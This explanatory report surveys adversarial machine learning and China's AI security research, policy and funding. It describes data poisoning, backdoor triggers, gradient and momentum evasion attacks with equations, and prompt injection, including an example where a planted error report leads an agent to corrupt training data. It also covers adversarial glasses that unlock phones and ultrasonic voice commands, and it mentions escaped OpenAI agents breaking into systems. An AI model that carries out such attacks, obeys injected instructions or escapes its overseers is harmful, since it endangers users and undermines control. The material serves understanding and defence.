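# Chinese research on AI security and adversarial machine learning

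## How machine-learning systems are attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. An attacker deliberately tampers with the data a system learns from, the inputs it receives or the tools it can use, so that it does something its operator did not intend. Machine learning is now used in face-recognition gates, malware filters, driver assistance and chatbots, so the damage ranges from a bad product recommendation to a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. Researchers in China publish more on these attacks than researchers in any other country, and Chinese ministries now treat some of the attacks as a matter of national security.

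A road-sign classifier, which identifies signs in a car's camera feed, shows how a machine-learning system learns. Engineers collect many thousands of photographs of signs, and people give each one a label such as "stop", "no entry" or "speed limit". A computer stores each photograph as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of the pixels. The model is a formula that uses a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn that grid into a score for every possible label. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with the correct label, computes a measure of the error (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The engineers then freeze the parameters and install the model in the car. No one writes a rule for what a stop sign is. The classifier relies on whichever pixel patterns went together with the label "stop" in training,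 and these may differ from the patterns a driver would look for.

The attacks exploit that gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks on the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. Stealing the password to the carmaker's server is therefore a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. The taxonomy classifies the remaining attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

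### Tampering with the training

Data poisoning means adding false or crafted data to a model's training data. If the makers of the road-sign classifier accept photographs from the public, an attacker can upload stop signs labelled "speed limit", and ordinary training will push the parameters towards the wrong answer. Enough bad data makes the classifier less accurate overall. That might satisfy a saboteur, but the engineers will probably notice, since they measure accuracy before release. A more careful attacker aims for one mistake, such as misreading the stop sign at a particular junction, and leaves the classifier's other answers unchanged. A small share of bad data can be enough for this.

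If a company labels its training pictures itself, an attacker cannot submit false labels but can still submit ordinary-looking pictures with slight changes that distort what the model learns, even when the labels are correct. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and consider it a more realistic threat than false labels in many settings.

Few attacks on training have been documented outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs access to the training process. Vassilev and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass emailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter; and a set of near-identical ransomware samples that someone submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Each of these systems kept learning from new material after its release, which gave attackers that access.

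A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor poisoning attack in 2017. To attack a road-sign classifier, for example, an attacker pastes a small yellow square onto some of the training photographs of stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit". The trained classifier then tends to label a stop sign "speed limit" when it sees a yellow square. Its clean accuracy, the share of untampered inputs it gets right, hardly changes, so the usual tests don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker can later trigger it by putting a yellow sticker on a real stop sign. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the real sign, and Vassilev and colleagues find no other attack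 in the literature that requires both kinds of access. Someone who supplies the finished model can instead alter its parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

### Fooling a model in use

An attacker who never gets near the training data can work on the input instead. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a trained model gets it wrong; NIST files these under "evasion". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to photograph x, and t for the label the attacker wants. The task is to find the smallest change δ for which

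f(x + δ) = t

The search runs the machinery of training in reverse. Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the parameters until the loss falls. The attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels until the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues later found a method that needs only a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the loss for the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower that loss. The formula changes every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. No single change is visible, but the combined effect of thousands of them makes the model misclassify a picture that any driver would recognise as a stop sign.

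An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong label the attacker wants. Targeted attacks are harder but often more useful. For example, it is worse for a car to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign than for a parking notice.

Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. A white-box attacker has these and also knows the architecture and training data. Vassilev and colleagues admit that this assumes a great deal, but justify it as a test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can only send it inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

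In a black-box attack, an attacker fools a classifier without access to its internals. If the classifier returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two labels, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also avoid most of the querying, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transferability. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, uses full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and then uses those examples against the target.

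Altering a real road sign is harder than altering an image file, because the alteration has to survive changes of distance, angle and light, and the limits of the camera. Attackers deal with this by optimising over many simulated views of the sign at once. Eykholt and colleagues did this successfully with black and white stickers on real road signs. Gradient methods show what a capable attacker could do, but criminals seldom use them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. None of the attackers had used optimisation; they had cropped, masked or blurred images instead.

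### Getting information out

A trained model can also leak information about its training data. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in that data. The simplest version relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the training examples, so if the loss on a photograph is below some threshold, the photograph was probably among them. For a road-sign model the harm is modest, since someone might learn that the carmaker had used pictures from a restricted site or a competitor's collection. But if a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

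In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker queries a classifier many times and uses its outputs to build a copy. According to work cited by Vassilev and colleagues, an exact copy isn't possible, but one that performs about as well at the same task may be good enough. A rival could copy a road-sign classifier to avoid paying for the training photographs. The copy is more valuable to an attacker, who can use it as a white-box model for designing stickers that fool the original.

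### Hijacking language models and agents

Large language models, which generate text and power chatbots, have a weakness that plain classifiers do not. Developers steer them with written instructions, but the model receives those instructions in the same stream of text as the material it has to process, and nothing reliably separates the two. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of the user's. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that a visitor typed into a web form.

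The attacker may be the user, who types a prompt that gets around the developer's restrictions (a "jailbreak" if the aim is forbidden output). In an indirect attack, a third party plants the text in a web page, email or document for someone else's chatbot to read, and the user is often the victim.

Prompt injection doesn't work on a road-sign classifier alone, because the classifier only turns pixels into a label and has no instructions to override. But suppose the carmaker uses an AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools, files and accounts, to maintain the classifier. The agent reads drivers' error reports, corrects labels and starts retraining. An attacker submits a report that includes an instruction, in plain English, to relabel every stop sign in a certain city. If the agent complies, it corrupts the training data as a poisoning attack would, without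 the attacker needing access to that data.

In retrieval manipulation, an attacker publishes false content on the web, and a chatbot finds it during a search and repeats it. The content contains no hidden command, and the attack doesn't change the model's parameters. Chinese officials often also call this data poisoning, although the attacker hasn't altered the training data. Removing the web page would therefore help, whereas retraining the model would not.

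The sources of data and models have meanwhile become harder to guard. Developers of large models rarely control the whole chain, as a firm does when it takes its own photographs and trains its own classifier. By one estimate in the NIST taxonomy, a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text, so developers gather it from across the web. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and change its content. Other firms then adapt the finished models instead of training their own. Researchers have planted backdoors that survived this further training, and a buyer cannot inspect billions of parameters as a programmer reads source code. Attackers can also practise on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This gives them white-box access,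 and the attacks they find sometimes transfer to closed commercial systems.

### The Chinese list, and the word anquan

*AI Security White Paper*, published by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2018, has four headings that largely match the NIST taxonomy: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, and the extraction of models or training data. It does not cover prompt injection, which is unsurprising because it predates the public chatbots. Huawei describes the sticker experiment of Eykholt and colleagues as making a "No Entry" sign register as a 45 km speed limit, whereas the NIST taxonomy refers to stop signs. The resemblance between the lists is no coincidence, since the attack papers that Huawei cites came from American and European universities and laboratories.

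Later Chinese lists include different sets of attacks. *Survey of Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Model* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on adversarial attacks, model theft and model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data from the model. *AISecMatrix*, a threat matrix with a Chinese title, is broader and lists data poisoning and adversarial examples alongside hardware backdoors and break-ins to the software that runs the model. NIST would leave out that last group.

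Huawei was more optimistic about defences than later research supports. Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples and adding them, correctly labelled, to the training set. Huawei claimed that this improves accuracy as well as resistance to attack, since the model sees more data. Vassilev and colleagues report that it usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and theirs is the safer conclusion because it draws on seven more years of experiments. Huawei also recommended network distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another to make it less sensitive to small changes. An attack by Carlini and Wagner defeated that defence, and Huawei's own white paper reports a 100 percent success rate for the same attack. Defences in this field are often defeated. Vassilev and colleagues mention one team that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another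 that circumvented 13 published defences. No one has proved the widely used machine-learning algorithms secure, as cryptographers can do for some of their algorithms under stated conditions.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", the prevention of accidental harm, and "security", protection against deliberate attack. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) comes from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its English edition uses "security" nearly throughout, with a note that "safety" is also possible. "Security" suits the document, which was written by staff of Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Tsinghua University, among others, and concentrates on the security of AI itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published that translation, also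 published an English version of a Chinese draft standard on generative AI, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. That version uses "safety" in most places, although the Chinese draft came with an English title containing the word "security".

*Anquan* has a broader meaning than either "safety" or "security". Another standard that CSET translated lists more than 30 risks, including biased algorithms, leaked personal data, copyright infringement and the handling of questions about China's political system. A Chinese think tank's white paper, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), includes Asimov's laws of robotics in its account of AI's "security implications". According to Decoding China's *Security*, national security (*guojia anquan*) extends to politics, the economy and culture, and its primary goal is to protect the Communist Party's rule.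 China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political aims remain central to the state's plans for AI, and that parts of what it calls AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may discuss a poisoned dataset, a faulty robot or a chatbot's answer about Party history, and quite possibly all three under one heading. The subject here is protection from deliberate attacks, such as dataset poisoning.

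## Who sets the priorities and pays for the research in China

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set a target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030. That was about thirty times the industry's 2018 value of 34.4 billion yuan, according to a 2019 TC260 white paper. The State Council also called, in general terms, for research on how AI would affect "national security and confidentiality", a system of early warnings, and better "cybersecurity protections for AI products and systems". The last phrase is broad enough to cover both data poisoning and ordinary security problems such as a stolen administrator's password. None of the passages that TC260 quotes from the plan mentions poisoning or adversarial examples, although academics had been publishing on both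 for years.

The industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020 was more practical. The ministry wanted developers of connected cars and smart-home devices to search for vulnerabilities, test their products, detect attacks and prepare emergency responses. It also wanted shared databases of known flaws and past cases, and more AI in cybersecurity products, for example to spot intrusions. Chinese plans often include both using AI to protect networks and the separate task of protecting AI itself, and a budget for "AI security" may pay for either.

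TC260's white paper listed attacks including adversarial examples, data poisoning, model stealing and impersonation, in which an attacker imitates a victim's face or voice to gain that person's access. It acknowledged that China had "no officially established security standards for AI itself". The committee's existing work covered products such as iris scanners, fingerprint readers and smart door locks.

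By 2026 one of these attacks, data poisoning, had entered government policy. In May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and public AI services, issued a document on AI agents with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (September 2026). The agencies told developers to guard against data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Since Chinese officials also use "data poisoning" for planted web content, the instruction may cover much more than training data.

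### Following the grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) and the National Key R&D Programme appear repeatedly in the papers' acknowledgements. The NSFC mainly supports basic research that academics propose and other academics review. Under the Key R&D Programme, which started in 2016, officials publish guidelines listing the problems they want solved, and teams from universities, institutes and companies compete for the money. A Key R&D grant is therefore better evidence than an NSFC grant that the state chose the subject. The NSFC also runs joint funds, with grant numbers beginning with U, in which a partner such as a ministry, province or company contributes money and helps set the topics.

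Chinese journals usually print grant numbers on an article's first page, so readers can check who paid for the research. Four surveys of the field came from a range of institutions. *Privacy and Security Issues in Machine Learning Systems* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) came from the Institute of Information Engineering, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Survey on Techniques, Applications and Security of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by researchers at Zhejiang University, covers methods of explaining a model's decisions and what those methods mean for security. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) came from Wuhan University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and Tsinghua University. *联邦学习的隐私保护与安全防御研究综述* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues), from Hunan University and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University,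 covers federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without handing over their data.

| Survey | Lead institution | National Key R&D | NSFC | Other public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Institute of Information Engineering | 2016QY04W0805 | U1836211, 61728209 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing, a national innovation project |
| Ji and colleagues | Zhejiang University | none | 61772466, U1836202 | Zhejiang province |
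| Li and colleagues | Wuhan University | 2020AAA0107700 | 61822207, U20B2049 | none |
| Xiao and colleagues | Hunan University | 2018YFB1701400 | 61873090, L1824034, L1924056 | Hunan province |

Every survey had NSFC funding, and all but the Zhejiang one also had a Key R&D grant. Three of the four had a grant from a joint fund too, so some partner outside the NSFC had an interest in the work. The state clearly pays for this research, but it is harder to tell whether it asked for these papers, because an acknowledgement only shows that the authors held a grant when they wrote, and academics often list every grant they have. The Institute of Information Engineering's Key R&D grant number begins with 2016, which suggests that the project began before the State Council's AI plan and so was not a response to it.

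The timing of the research suggests that scientific fashion drove it as much as policy did. In a review of about 150 studies from around the world, He and colleagues found that the number published doubled in 2017 and rose by another 61.5 percent in 2018. They traced the interest in adversarial attacks to the work of Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. Their sample favoured leading conferences, highly cited papers and recent work on popular topics, so it measures attention better than total output. Half of the attack studies concerned adversarial examples. The fewest concerned model theft, which He and colleagues said had plenty of room for new research. Academics looking for a new topic would notice this opening even without a ministry's guidelines.

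Public money for security also pays for research on attacks. By He and colleagues' count, 72 of the studies developed or examined attacks and 65 dealt with defences. Li and colleagues argued openly for this approach, saying that stronger attacks lead to better defences. They complained that most researchers work on one weakness at a time, and proposed a framework in which attacks support one another. For example, stealing a model can help an attacker create adversarial examples. In the matching defence they proposed, developers check where the data came from and repair weak points in the model before release. After release, filters catch suspicious inputs, which the developers use to strengthen the model. Li and colleagues reported no trial of the combined system.

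Some researchers appear on several projects. Shen Chao of Xi'an Jiaotong University co-wrote the Wuhan-led survey and *机器学习模型安全与隐私研究综述* (Ji, Du and colleagues, 2021), a broader Zhejiang survey of security and privacy. He also worked with Wuhan and Tsinghua colleagues on *面向机器学习模型安全的测试与修复* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to test and repair insecure models. A few well-connected groups can give a field a common direction without instruction from Beijing, although a ministry would also be likely to consult them when drafting its guidelines.

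The introductions to Chinese papers on AI security often sound like official documents. Zhang and colleagues warned that hidden flaws in models endanger life, property and even national security. *机器学习的安全问题及隐私保护* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a survey from Shanghai Ocean University, opened by describing AI as a strategy that countries pursue for competitiveness and national security, and soon turned to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Its body covers encryption and other ways to keep training data private. Academics in most countries write their opening paragraphs with funders in mind, so these passages are weak evidence of what motivated the research.

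### What officials say they want

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and secret police agency, gave an unusually full account of the official motives on 13 September 2026. His article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages, listed six major risks from AI, beginning with threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He accused "hostile forces" of using generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. According to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a post on a translator's blog, the ministry fears that networks producing such rumours could pass for human beings and endanger the Communist Party's hold on power.

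The article drew attention abroad because Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, since such models can find software flaws and help turn them into weapons much faster than before. He thought they could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

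Most of the risks that the press reported from Chen's article are harmful uses of AI, such as spreading propaganda, breaking into a power company or searching the web for state secrets. The MSS has addressed a separate problem, tampering with models, in its public warnings about data poisoning. A minister worried about foreign hackers has good reason to fund research on both problems, but it would be a mistake to read the article as a programme for adversarial machine learning.

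He also wrote about independence from foreign technology. According to *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* in The Business Times, he wrote that countries that lead in AI may cite national security to restrict exports, "monopolise" industry standards and keep their models closed. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models, partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. The American company, which hosts AI models, told reporters that it had used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.AI, to analyse a July 2026 break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. However, open weights also help attackers by giving them a copy to practise on.

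The economic motive may account for more of the spending. Hospitals and banks will hesitate to install a model that an outsider can fool with something as simple as a sticker. Li and colleagues expected security to become the biggest obstacle to wider use of AI, and TC260 presented security standards as a foundation for the industry's growth. The economic stakes rose in 2025, when the State Council launched "AI Plus". Cowhig describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life, with no single fund behind it. By mid-2026 more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications. Even Chen linked his warnings to AI's development. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system of risk control soon, so that AI could develop in a healthy and orderly way. He did not mention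 the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI, made in the same days, to slow the most advanced work.

### A crowded field of agencies

Several bodies share responsibility for this work. The CAC has the most direct power over companies because it regulates public AI services. TC260 writes the cybersecurity standards, and a think tank under the industry ministry published its white paper. The industry ministry also sets technical policy for manufacturers and telecoms firms. The MSS warns the public and the rest of the government about foreign threats. The science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019. A year earlier, the Standardization Administration had created a general working group on AI standards, separate from TC260. The communications industry's standards association also began studying the security of AI services.

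Other agencies set rules for particular products. The industry, public security and transport ministries jointly wrote the early rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads. The civil aviation authority regulated drones, and the central bank and other financial regulators required firms to disclose flaws in the algorithms that give investment advice. In 2019, a carmaker worried about doctored road signs could have asked three ministries and at least two standards bodies for guidance, but there was no security standard for the model itself.

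The central leadership tries to coordinate these efforts. The official guidelines for a national AI standards system, in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021), describe their purpose as carrying out decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. TC260 opened its white paper with a call by Xi Jinping, the Party leader, to study and guard against AI's potential risks. These references show that authority lies with the central leadership, but a standards committee still has to decide what makes a face-recognition gate safe.

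Much of that detail comes from companies. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the official release of TC260's white paper to 27 December 2019 and counts 29 organisations among its compilers. According to the white paper's own list, 21 of them were companies. These included big technology companies as well as security firms such as 360, Qi An Xin and NSFOCUS, which stood to gain sales if readers took the warnings seriously. The appendix describes the security work of eight companies and one university, Tsinghua, whose RealSafe platform generates adversarial attacks for testing. Neither the CAC nor the MSS is on the list of compilers.

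### Directed research, or research with a sponsor?

The foreign names in these documents suggest that this was not a closed national effort. IBM's Chinese subsidiary helped compile TC260's white paper and contributed one of the case studies. Li Bo of the University of Illinois co-wrote the 2019 Zhejiang survey on interpretability. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, set up a group on securing AI in September 2019, a month before the date on TC260's white paper. Huawei's British arm was a founding member, along with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and BT (ETSI, 2022).

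These ties may be weaker today. *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Zhejiang and five other institutions, all Chinese, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. One author list cannot establish a trend, but the collaborations from 2019 are not reliable evidence of ties in 2026 either.

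Chinese researchers also publish their attacks in journals that anyone can read, often with English abstracts, so foreign defenders can use the results as easily as the Chinese state can. They criticise official work in the same journals. Li and colleagues found that TC260's security framework defined the subject broadly but offered no specific defences. They thought RealSafe was too narrow because it dealt only with adversarial examples, and faulted Huawei for matching a defence to each threat without considering how the defences would work together. Openness doesn't rule out state direction, since a government may want its scientists to earn a reputation abroad and to train students on published problems. But the open literature is a poor guide to whatever the security services keep for themselves.

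Companies have commercial reasons to talk about national security. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reports that Zhou, the founder of 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a cybersecurity conference in June 2026, said that China needed its own system for attack and defence, and offered his company's product. In April, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) had described the American model as both a pressure and an opportunity. It expected the model to speed up the shift to domestic technology and predicted that leading Chinese firms with their own security models would gain considerably. Zhou may well believe his warning, but it is weaker evidence of the danger because he is selling a product to counter it. 360 also contributed to TC260's white paper.

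The evidence suggests that the state pays for much of the research and names broad subjects, while academics and companies choose most of the specific problems. Key R&D grants are the main exception, because officials write the guidelines. The state controls products much more tightly. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, and they released several major ones only after the rules took effect that August.

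## Attacks on image, voice and driving systems

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), from Tsinghua University in Beijing, first made Chinese researchers prominent in this field. The NSFC, the city of Beijing, Nvidia, Microsoft Research Asia and a joint institute with Intel funded the work. The paper addresses the hardest version of the black-box attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker cannot query the target model and must rely on an adversarial example made on another model, the source.

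Adversarial examples can transfer between models because models that learn the same task tend to place the boundaries between labels in similar positions. A change that pushes a photograph over the boundary in one model will often push it over in another. But close to any photograph, a model may also have small pockets of error that no other model shares, and an adversarial example in one of these fools only the source model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the share of examples that transfer between a few percent and almost 100 percent, depending on the models and the data.

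### How momentum improves transfer

The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line over the full distance ε. Often it doesn't, so the attack fails on many images even when the attacker has the model's parameters. The later iterative method takes T smaller steps, each of size α = ε/T, and recalculates the gradient before every step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))

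This fools the source model almost every time, but the examples transfer worse, because the method follows every local bump in the source model's loss. Dong and colleagues compared this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on anything new. Their remedy was to keep a running total of the gradients and follow that:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁

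xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. The L1 norm ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it keeps one large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0 the formula reduces to the iterative method. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the normalized gradients so far.

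A two-pixel image can show the difference. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most 3 brightness levels in three steps, so α = 1, and set μ = 1. The source model's loss rises with the second pixel at a constant slope of 1. For the first pixel, the slope is 3 at the original value, −1 at one level brighter, and 3 again at two levels brighter. This dip is specific to the source model.

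| Step | Gradient | Iterative: total change | Momentum: running total g | Momentum: total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.25, 0.75) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1.00, 1.00) | (3, 3) |

At step 2, the iterative attack follows the negative slope and moves the first pixel back to where it started. The momentum attack divides the gradient (−1, 1) by its L1 norm, 2, and adds the result to the earlier total of (0.75, 0.25), which gives (0.25, 0.75). Both entries are still positive, so the attack continues through the dip. Against an unseen model that has no dip and gives the wrong label once the two changes add up to more than 5, the iterative attack reaches a total of 4 and fails, while the momentum attack reaches 6 and succeeds.

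An attack with momentum still responds to new gradients. If the slope had still been −1 at the third step, the total for the first pixel would have fallen to −0.25 and the attack would have reversed direction on that pixel. The one-step method would also have reached (3, 3) here, which is consistent with it fooling unseen models more often than the iterative method does. But the one-step method cannot correct itself when the first gradient is misleading.

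Dong and colleagues tested all three methods on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They chose photographs that every model under test classified correctly. They generated the attacks on Inception v3 in ten steps, allowing brightness changes of up to 16 levels out of 255. The table lists the attack success rates.

| Method | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 (unseen) | ResNet-152 (unseen) |
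|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

Momentum helps, but the reason is less certain. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive steps and found that the momentum attack changed direction less, as their theory predicted. They also acknowledged that momentum might help simply because steadier steps produce a larger overall change. The two-pixel example has the same ambiguity. Both attacks stay within the limit of 3 levels per pixel, but the straight-line length of the change is about 3.2 for the iterative attack and 4.2 for the momentum attack.

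Using several source models at once helped even more. The Tsinghua team averaged the models' raw scores, before they were converted into probabilities, and ran the momentum attack on the average. With three source models, the examples fooled an unseen Inception v3 in 87.9 percent of cases, compared with 72.1 percent for the iterative method and 45.7 percent for the one-step method. Dong and colleagues compared this to ordinary training, with the adversarial example in place of the model and the source models in place of the training data. More source models help an adversarial example work on new models, just as more data usually helps a model handle new cases.

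### The 2017 competition

Tsinghua's team won all three tracks of a competition that Google's research group Google Brain ran at the 2017 NIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting. The organisers received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. They ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 unpublished images, and each attack could change a pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels, a limit set at random. An outside test like this is stronger evidence than a test by an attack's inventors, who choose which models to test it on.

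| Track | What the score measures | Tsinghua | Best baseline | Tsinghua's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | wrong labels caused | 78.2% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Targeted attack | chosen labels caused | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Defence | correct labels given | 95.3% | 77.3% | 11.8% |

The untargeted win was narrow. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile in Sweden, scored 77.7 percent, and Huang's attack still worked 34.1 percent of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The Tsinghua team found that its targeted examples did not transfer to other models at all, so it attacked several widely used public models directly. Its targeted score probably reflects how many defenders had built on those models. Tsinghua's own defence used four ready-made classifiers, at least one of which the team had also used to generate its attacks.

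That defence, which *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes in full, cleans an image before classifying it. The team distorted 20,000 ImageNet pictures with known attacks and trained a second network to predict the distortion, which the system then subtracts. A picture can look clean and still mislead a classifier, so the team trained the network to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned picture match its response to the original, rather than to match the original pixels.

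The winning defence labelled an average of 95.3 percent of images correctly, but only 11.8 percent against the most effective attack in the contest. The worst case matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. The best worst-case score was 53.6 percent, from an entry that finished 24th. Even these results came from attackers who could not query the defences. Kurakin and colleagues noted that defences which filter the image first can work in that situation but fail against an attacker who knows about the filter.

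### Unlocking phones with printed glasses

In the contest, attackers could set each pixel exactly. RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, didn't have that control when it attacked face recognition on phones, because its images had to pass through a camera. Kang (2021), *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, describes the method. The testers took a photograph of the phone's owner and used an algorithm to generate a pattern for the area around the eyes. They printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it to a spectacle frame. A tester then put on the glasses and looked at the phone.

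RealAI tested custom glasses designed to fool face unlock on 20 phones. According to BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, the testers had registered the same face on all of them. The 19 Android phones came from China's five biggest phone brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The testers unlocked all 19 within 15 minutes. The iPhone 11 stayed locked, probably because Apple's system uses infrared light to measure the depth of a face, and a flat print has no depth. RealAI also got past the face checks in some government and financial apps, and a tester opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

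The result of 19 out of 20 is less impressive because an ordinary photograph could unlock some phones at the time. Android Authority's *Face unlock easily defeated with photo in over 30 smartphone models* (2019) reports that a Dutch consumer group had unlocked 42 of 110 phones with a good picture of the owner. Kang mentions no trial with a plain photograph, or with glasses that lacked the adversarial pattern, so it is hard to know how much the pattern contributed. The results with the apps are harder to dismiss, because a person wearing glasses can blink or turn their head if an app asks, which a photograph can't do.

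RealAI warned that the algorithm was difficult to develop but that anyone could use it once someone published the code. Thieves may not need the algorithm, as the British consumer organisation Which? still finds that a photo of the owner unlocks many new phones, though not iPhones, recent Google Pixels or a few of the more expensive Android models. Taylor reports in *Face Unlock on Many Android Phones Can Be Fooled by a Photo* that 133 of the 208 phones Which? had tested since October 2022 failed. The failure rate was 72 percent in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025.

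### Voice commands in ultrasound

Six researchers at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou found a way to give voice assistants orders that people nearby cannot hear. Their attack, described in *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), uses ultrasound, which is sound above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. A speech-recognition system shouldn't respond to ultrasound either, because it is designed for the frequencies of a human voice and the device filters out anything higher. The attack exploits a flaw in the microphone, which picks up the sound before it is filtered.

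An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal in proportion to the sound. A real one adds a small amount of the sound squared:

s_out = A · s_in + B · s_in²

The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency f and varies its loudness to follow the recorded command m:

s_in = (1 + m) · cos(2πft)

Squaring this gives two parts:

s_in² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

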